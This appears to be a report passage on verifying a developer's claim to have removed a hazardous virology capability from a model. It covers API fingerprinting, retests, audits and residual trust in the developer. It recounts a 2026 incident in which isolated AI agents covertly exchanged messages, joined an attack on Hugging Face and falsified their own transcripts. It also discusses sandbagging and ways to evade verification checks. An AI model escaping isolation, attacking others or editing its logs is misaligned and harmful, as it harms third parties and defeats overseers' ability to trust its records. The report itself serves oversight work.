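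*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and watches for changes in the probabilities of the reply's first token. Where an interface returns only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues instead look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which one the model outputs.

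In the table, a detection score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

| Check | Measured performance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprint | No errors in practice | Works only on a file the verifier can read |
| Attestation | No statistical error | Relies on secure hardware, and covers only the servers that have it |
| Replayed answers | Score above 0.999 within 300 tokens for a model compressed to 4 bits per weight | Small changes are harder to see if the processors differ |
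| *API-TAIL*, 200 answers | At most 6.9% false alarms; caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Can miss close relatives of the model |
| Recorded answers, 250 requests | Told 16 models apart in all 240 pairings | These tests replaced the model for every request |
| Token probabilities | Score of 0.915, against 0.670 for the 2024 method | Only 23% of the interfaces checked return probabilities |

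*API-TAIL*'s weakness is serious for a removal claim. In one setting, the provider replaced 10% of the answers with answers from an older model in the same family, and the test never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. Tarn would be most tempted to substitute an unfiltered twin or an earlier checkpoint, which could resemble Tarn-1 even more closely.

Replacing only a small share of answers makes detection even harder. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), if a share ε of traffic goes to another model, the number of requests needed to detect it grows in proportion to 1/ε when the two models give clearly different answers, and to 1/ε² when the difference is slight. If the share falls from 10% to 1%, the verifier needs 10 times as many requests in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

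Even if Tarn is honest, weekly checks with a 6.9% false alarm rate would also have a 98% chance of raising at least one false alarm a year. Requiring a second alarm on fresh prompts would cut the rate to about 0.5% per check, if the errors are independent.

Running probability tracking every hour costs about 14 cents a year per interface. It can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning but is less reliable when a developer trains only a small add-on. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 live interfaces for more than four months. At the provider Fireworks, they saw likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per interface per year. New hardware or software can also trigger an alarm, so the verifier should treat one as a reason to retest the model rather than as proof that the capability has returned.

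A deceptive Tarn could still recognise the verifier's prompts and send only those to the tested model. The verifier should therefore send its prompts through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with ordinary requests.

### A register, retests and an expiry date

Tarn and the verifier can combine these checks in a procedure that they agree on before the finding is published:

1. Tarn keeps a register of every version it serves. Each entry gives the fingerprint, the models it came from (including teachers and merge partners), any new training data, the tools, the safeguards and the products that use it.
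2. Tarn gives notice of planned changes, 20 business days ahead if they need a full retest and 5 if they need a partial one. It reports unplanned changes, such as a server fault or a forgotten dataset, within two business days of discovering them.
3. The verifier runs a partial retest after small updates, new tools and confirmed alarms. This consists of a few hundred secret questions with safeguards off, plus brief training on one worked solution. It runs a full retest after a merge, distillation, a change to the filter, a failed partial retest, or the release of a successor.
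4. The finding expires after six months unless the verifier renews it.
5. If Tarn misses a notice or refuses a retest, the verifier suspends the finding, and Tarn restores its full safeguards. If a retest fails, the verifier withdraws the finding publicly and says which versions are affected.

A finding should have an expiry date even if the weights haven't changed, because testers keep getting better at drawing out what a model can do. AISI expects that budgets above 100 million tokens would raise success rates on its ranges. The leading models used for comparison also improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks they could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about 2.4-fold in six months. A finding that Tarn-1 is "close to the best models" or "far behind them" would therefore soon be out of date.

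A finding about one model should never pass automatically to its successor, because capabilities can change quickly between them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on that range, while the two Astra models solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public can do with these models.

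### How the EU rules compare

The AI Act requires developers to keep their technical documentation up to date. The EU's voluntary code of practice is closer to the procedure above. A developer that signs it agrees to update its safety report when something materially undermines the earlier reasoning, such as further training or new tools. It must finish the update before releasing a deliberate change. It must also send an update for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed.

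The triggers are sensible, but the developer decides whether a change is material and writes the update. The code also doesn't provide for an outside finding that could lapse. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, so one "model" in EU law can include many versions with different fingerprints. Tarn could therefore have up-to-date paperwork for Tarn-1 while the verifier's finding covered a version that no customer still uses.

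Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. For Tarn-1, a third is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training it on 300 million tokens, as in EleutherAI's longest relearning runs, would take about 1.8 × 10²¹. Someone could train it on a thousand times as much virology text and still stay well below the threshold, and merging two models would take very little computation.

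### Who answers for variants of published weights

The gap matters most when Tarn has published its weights, because it can't recall the copies or force anyone to register a variant. A person who restores the capability may break other laws, but will rarely take on a model provider's duties under the AI Act. Tarn remains responsible for the original model. If Tarn-1 poses a systemic risk, Tarn must assess that risk even if it publishes the model under an open licence. The risk foreseeably includes someone cheaply retraining the model to restore the capability.

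The durability statement offers a fair way to divide responsibility. Suppose Tarn claimed that restoring the virology capability would take at least 100 million tokens. If somebody does it with 5 million, the claim was false, and Tarn is responsible for withdrawing it and warning users. If it takes 500 million, the claim stands, and whoever made the variant is mainly responsible for it. Operators of a website hosting the variant should also remove it once they learn what it can do, although other copies will survive.

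The verifier should finish the relearning test before Tarn publishes the weights, and allow a wide safety margin. It should also include the tested file's fingerprint in its finding, so that anyone who downloads a variant can tell that the finding does not cover it.

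## What still rests on trust in the developer

Even when a finding identifies the right weights and hasn't expired, it depends on things the verifier could not check. *Residual trust* is what the verifier must still believe about Tarn after making every available check. For Tarn-1, five of these beliefs matter most.

| Belief | Cheapest measure that reduces the trust needed | What remains after it |
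|---|---|---|
| The corpus and logs are complete | Pick random entries in one record and look for them in another, such as training log entries in the corpus | Tarn wrote both records, so both may lack the same file |
| Tarn did no undeclared training | Compare a signed list of all training runs with the cloud provider's bills | Runs too small to show up on a bill |
| The tested weights are the released ones | Print the weights' fingerprint in the test results and compare it with the download or an attestation | Servers that provide no attestation |
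| The baseline is fair | Retrain the smallest baseline from Tarn's data and code | The larger baselines, which only Tarn can afford to train |
| Staff answered truthfully | Put the same questions to several people separately, without managers present | A shared mistake or a rehearsed answer |

These measures cost little, so the verifier should ask for all five, but some leave the verifier relying on trust much more than others. If Tarn publishes its weights, a fingerprint settles the third belief almost completely. Undeclared training is much harder to rule out, because training Tarn-1 on another 300 million tokens would cost less than $4,000.

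Tarn could make its filter look more effective by giving the unfiltered baseline extra virology text, which is easy to overlook because the baseline isn't part of the product. An outside checker could test for this by retraining a baseline with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, which takes less than an hour on one H100. A model that small can't answer virology questions, but if Tarn's baseline was fair, it should predict virology text about as well as Tarn reported.

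### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the verifier is initially 70% confident that Tarn removed the capability, and a model without it passes the tests 95% of the time. How much a pass should change the verifier's confidence then depends on how often a model that still has the capability would also pass.

Imagine 1,000 developers in Tarn's position. The removal worked for 700 of them, and 665 of their models pass. If the other 300 models have a 30% chance of passing, 90 of them pass as well. So 665 of the 755 passing models, or 88%, really lack the capability. If the chance is only 5%, 15 of the 300 pass, and the share rises to 98%. The general formula is

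P(removed | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where *p* is the starting belief, *a* is the chance that a cleaned model passes, and *b* is the chance that an uncleaned one does.

Lowering *b* from 30% to 5% cuts the remaining doubt from 12% to 2%, while raising *a* from 95% to 100% would barely reduce it. The verifier should therefore prioritize tests that uncleaned models fail, even if a few honest developers have to repeat a test.

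It also has to measure *b*. One way is to build models that have the knowledge but hide it, as Taylor and colleagues did for their study of sandbagging, and count how many pass. If none of 60 such models passes, *b* is probably below 5%. But this would only show how the tests perform against models the verifier knows how to build. A developer with more money and a strong motive might build a model that hides its knowledge better.

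People also start from different beliefs. A sceptic who gives Tarn a 30% chance of being right should raise that to 58% after a pass if *b* is 30%, and to 89% if *b* is 5%. The verifier should publish its estimates of *a* and *b* so that readers can do this calculation from their own starting beliefs.

### Why several passes may count as one

Passing three tests looks like much stronger evidence than passing one. If a model that still had the hazardous capabilities had a 30% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it would pass all three only 2.7% of the time. A verifier who was 70% confident that the capabilities had been removed would become 99% confident after three passes.

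Tests that use evidence supplied by Tarn are not independent, because one mistake by Tarn can affect several of them. If Tarn's staff load the wrong checkpoint onto the test server, the virology questions, the probe and the relearning test all measure the wrong model. If they forget to include a folder, it will be missing from the directory, the random sample and the classifier's counts.

Suppose that in 10% of the cases where the capability remains, the evidence is wrong and every test passes. Each test still has a 30% chance of passing a model that has the capability, but all three now pass such a model 11% of the time, and the verifier's confidence that the capability is gone reaches only 95%. More tests of the same kind could not raise that confidence above 96%. Reducing the shared error from 10% to 1%, perhaps through attestation, would raise it to 98% with the original three tests.

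Before adding up the passed tests, the verifier should work out which single mistake or lie could have produced all of those passes. It should then run a test that the same mistake or lie could not affect. Evidence that Tarn never handled is especially valuable, such as a cloud provider's records or a public copy of the web crawl.

Deliberate deception is the worst shared cause of failure across tests, because the developer can adapt it to each one. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to check unlearning, mainly for requests to delete personal data. It assumes that a dishonest provider, who controls the data, the training process, the logs and the final weights, may claim to have removed data that still influences the model. Research has found that such a provider can defeat existing checks on unlearning.

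A provider can also mislead people without faking anything. Researchers have no agreed definition of forgetting, so a model can pass one check and fail another, and the provider can report only the pass. Agreeing on the tests beforehand prevents this.

Xue and colleagues found that the checks with the strongest mathematical guarantees usually need access to the model's internals and training records, which the provider holds.

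### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit needs to know how much the auditor relied on the developer's honesty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and all but the first depended on new investment.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor assumes about the company | Feasible |
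|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Its statements are largely true | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence, cherry-picked results, practice that departs from policy | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the parts not sampled resemble those that were | Early to mid-2026 |
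| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | It has not compromised the monitoring or colluded with others | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nothing about its honesty, only that it has no evasion method unknown to the auditors | Perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues describe these figures as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have an interest in demand for audits, but they are frank about what each level misses.

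The levels roughly match the four kinds of developer that Tarn might be. AAL-1 is enough if Tarn is right and honest. AAL-2 should catch many honest mistakes and much selective reporting. If Tarn is deceptive, at least AAL-3 is needed, and a very sceptical reader would not accept even that when the stakes are very high.

At AAL-1, auditors get several versions of the model but only the company's own statements about training, so the audit can support a removal claim's statement about capabilities but not its statement about data. Auditors first see part of the training data at AAL-2. A developer that wants credit for its filter should therefore expect an AAL-2 audit, though such an audit assumes that the developer is acting in good faith.

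AAL-4 may be harder to reach than its description suggests, because an auditor who promises to detect small hidden training runs would have to find even one that costs less than $4,000.

A good result at any level can also mislead people about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing the best-behaved system and treating it as typical. Tarn-1 might pass every test while Tarn's own staff use an unfiltered model for their daily work.

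### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed recent example of outsiders working with evidence that a company controlled involves an incident, not a claim to have removed a capability. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during hacking exercises found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

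Three researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail. OpenAI requested one of the seven agreed questions and set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how good its own investigation was. OpenAI had a right to redact, but not to remove a general description of the scope and terms.

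The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and checked whether they had transcripts from the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

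OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection. They also learned for the first time that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, usually as small experiments. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such changes.

Tarn's verifier can copy this method, because it requires only two records from different systems. The message board exposed the gap in the transcripts even though OpenAI supplied both. The falsified transcripts also show that a log can be wrong even when the company is honest. If AI agents ran part of Tarn's data pipeline, the verifier should ask whether those agents could edit its logs.

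The researchers also relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and that no critical step was missing from the days before. They saw no sign of redaction, but they could not query the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The researchers also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of their analysis, because there was far too much text to read themselves. They ran it on about $400,000 of free credits. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they write that they might not have noticed if it had. A verifier who uses a language model to read Tarn's documents should use one that Tarn did not build.

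OpenAI made limited redactions. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Every finding should include a statement like this because it is very useful to readers.

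OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings. OpenAI published the 37-page report on the same day as the 91-page outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

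OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders during a live investigation and for confirming the gap in its own evidence. Still, it could have stopped inviting them after the first visit, and the researchers would then have had to publish with less than a third of the record. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash.

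### Whom the verifier depends on

Readers also have to trust the verifier. METR took no payment for the investigation apart from the free credits, but it needs companies to keep inviting it. It explains in a footnote to its report that it relies on good working relationships with them and did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and few organisations disclose such pressure so openly.

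Paying the verifier a fixed fee doesn't remove the pressure to report a favourable result. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on one. A contract for three rounds of testing instead of one would help, because Tarn could not end the relationship after a bad first result. An even better arrangement would be for Tarn and other developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to choose the verifier.

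Auditors in other industries often have to limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues suspect these limits may be too strict for a field with so few frontier developers. They also recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that people wait before moving between companies and auditors.

Evaluators' personal ties became a subject of public dispute in September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for being close to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of the lead investigators in the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano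 joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit.

The verifier should publish the relevant jobs, shareholdings and family ties of everyone on the team, so that readers don't have to learn about them from a journalist. A tie to the developer doesn't show that anyone altered a conclusion, and the field is so small that excluding everyone with a connection could leave nobody qualified to do the work.

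Government verifiers face political pressure. According to Associated Press reporting in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, even though the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. An administration has an interest in the centre's results if it wants American models to sell well or is in a dispute with a particular developer.

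Every verifier faces pressures that could bias its conclusions, so it helps to use two that face different pressures. If a nonprofit that needs Tarn's goodwill reaches the same conclusion as a foreign safety institute that doesn't, and each used its own samples, bias becomes a less likely explanation. Both could still be wrong if Tarn gave them the same false evidence.

### Penalties, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

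When the verifier can't check a statement, it can at least make a false one riskier to make. Tarn should put each of the five beliefs in writing and have a named executive sign them. This takes an afternoon, and it often exposes honest mistakes, because most people check a statement before they sign it.

A penalty deters lying only in proportion to the chance of discovery. With a 5% chance of discovery, a maximum EU fine of €300 million has an expected cost of €15 million, which a developer might accept to avoid a long delay. At the same 5% chance, California's maximum of $1 million per violation has an expected cost of $50,000 per violation.

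Whistleblowers can raise the chance of exposing an undeclared dataset more cheaply than most technical measures can. Suppose ten employees know about the dataset, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 65%. If only two know, it falls to 19%. The real figures are probably lower, because colleagues influence each other and may own shares in the company. Whistleblowers also can't report a dataset that everyone has forgotten.

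Even if employees are protected from dismissal, a confidentiality agreement can still prevent them from describing the training data. Tarn should waive such agreements for conversations with the verifier and give everyone who worked on the data a direct contact at the verifier. A tip isn't proof, since the employee may be mistaken or resentful, but it can direct the verifier to a particular folder or date, which is much easier to check than the whole collection. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would also pay rewards for reports of unaccounted-for computing power.

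An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for months and sees events as they happen. Anthropic announced such a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues see a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but have less access. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off for a company's own auditors, who expose fewer secrets than an outside firm but whose independence is more doubtful.

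Embedding an evaluator with the developer is particularly useful for checking removal claims because much of the evidence is hard to recreate later. An evaluator who is present when Tarn runs its filter can record the threshold and watch Tarn publish its commitments. But the evaluator may come to like the team and share its assumptions, and will see only the meetings and systems that Tarn opens to them.

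The best arrangement is to separate gathering evidence from judging it. The embedded evaluator would preserve records and report gaps directly to an outside verifier, without needing Tarn's approval. The verifier would write the finding. Someone other than Tarn should pay the evaluator, and a new evaluator should take over each year.

### Wording the finding

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and the reasons for them, and list any omissions, including those caused by the company denying access. They think the auditor should, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. For a claim that a capability has been removed, a simple rule would be to withhold any conclusion that the refused material could overturn.

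The finding should give a separate result for each statement, because a single "pass" would hide the difference between what the verifier measured and what it accepted. A finding on Tarn-1 by a fictional safety institute might read as follows:

The Institute's finding on Tarn-1 relies on Tarn's word that it trained the model only on the document collection under review, that its logs are complete, that its staff answered truthfully, and that customers receive the tested weights. Tarn published no commitments before training, and the Institute could not observe the original filtering run, although Tarn's present filter reproduced the logged scores of 3,000 random documents. The Institute concludes with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100,000 of the 9.8 billion documents Tarn made available is hazardous. Tarn withheld another 200 million licensed documents, citing its contracts. These could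 contain more hazardous documents than Tarn's published limit allows, so the Institute does not confirm that limit for the whole collection. If Tarn trained the model on other data, the results on process and data do not apply to Tarn-1. The capability and durability results would still apply to the tested weights. With safeguards off and without web search, these scored 27% on 400 secret four-option virology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and they remained below the agreed mark of 60% after further training on 100 million tokens of virology text.

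The finding doesn't mention a baseline because none of its conclusions depends on one. If the Institute had used Tarn's small models to argue that the filter caused the low score, it would have had to list the fairness of that comparison among the things it took on trust.

Most people will read only a summary, probably in Tarn's announcement. The Institute should therefore write the summary too: "We could not get Tarn-1 past the agreed virology mark, but we could not confirm Tarn's claim about its training data." Tarn may want to quote only the first half, so the contract should require it to print the whole sentence.
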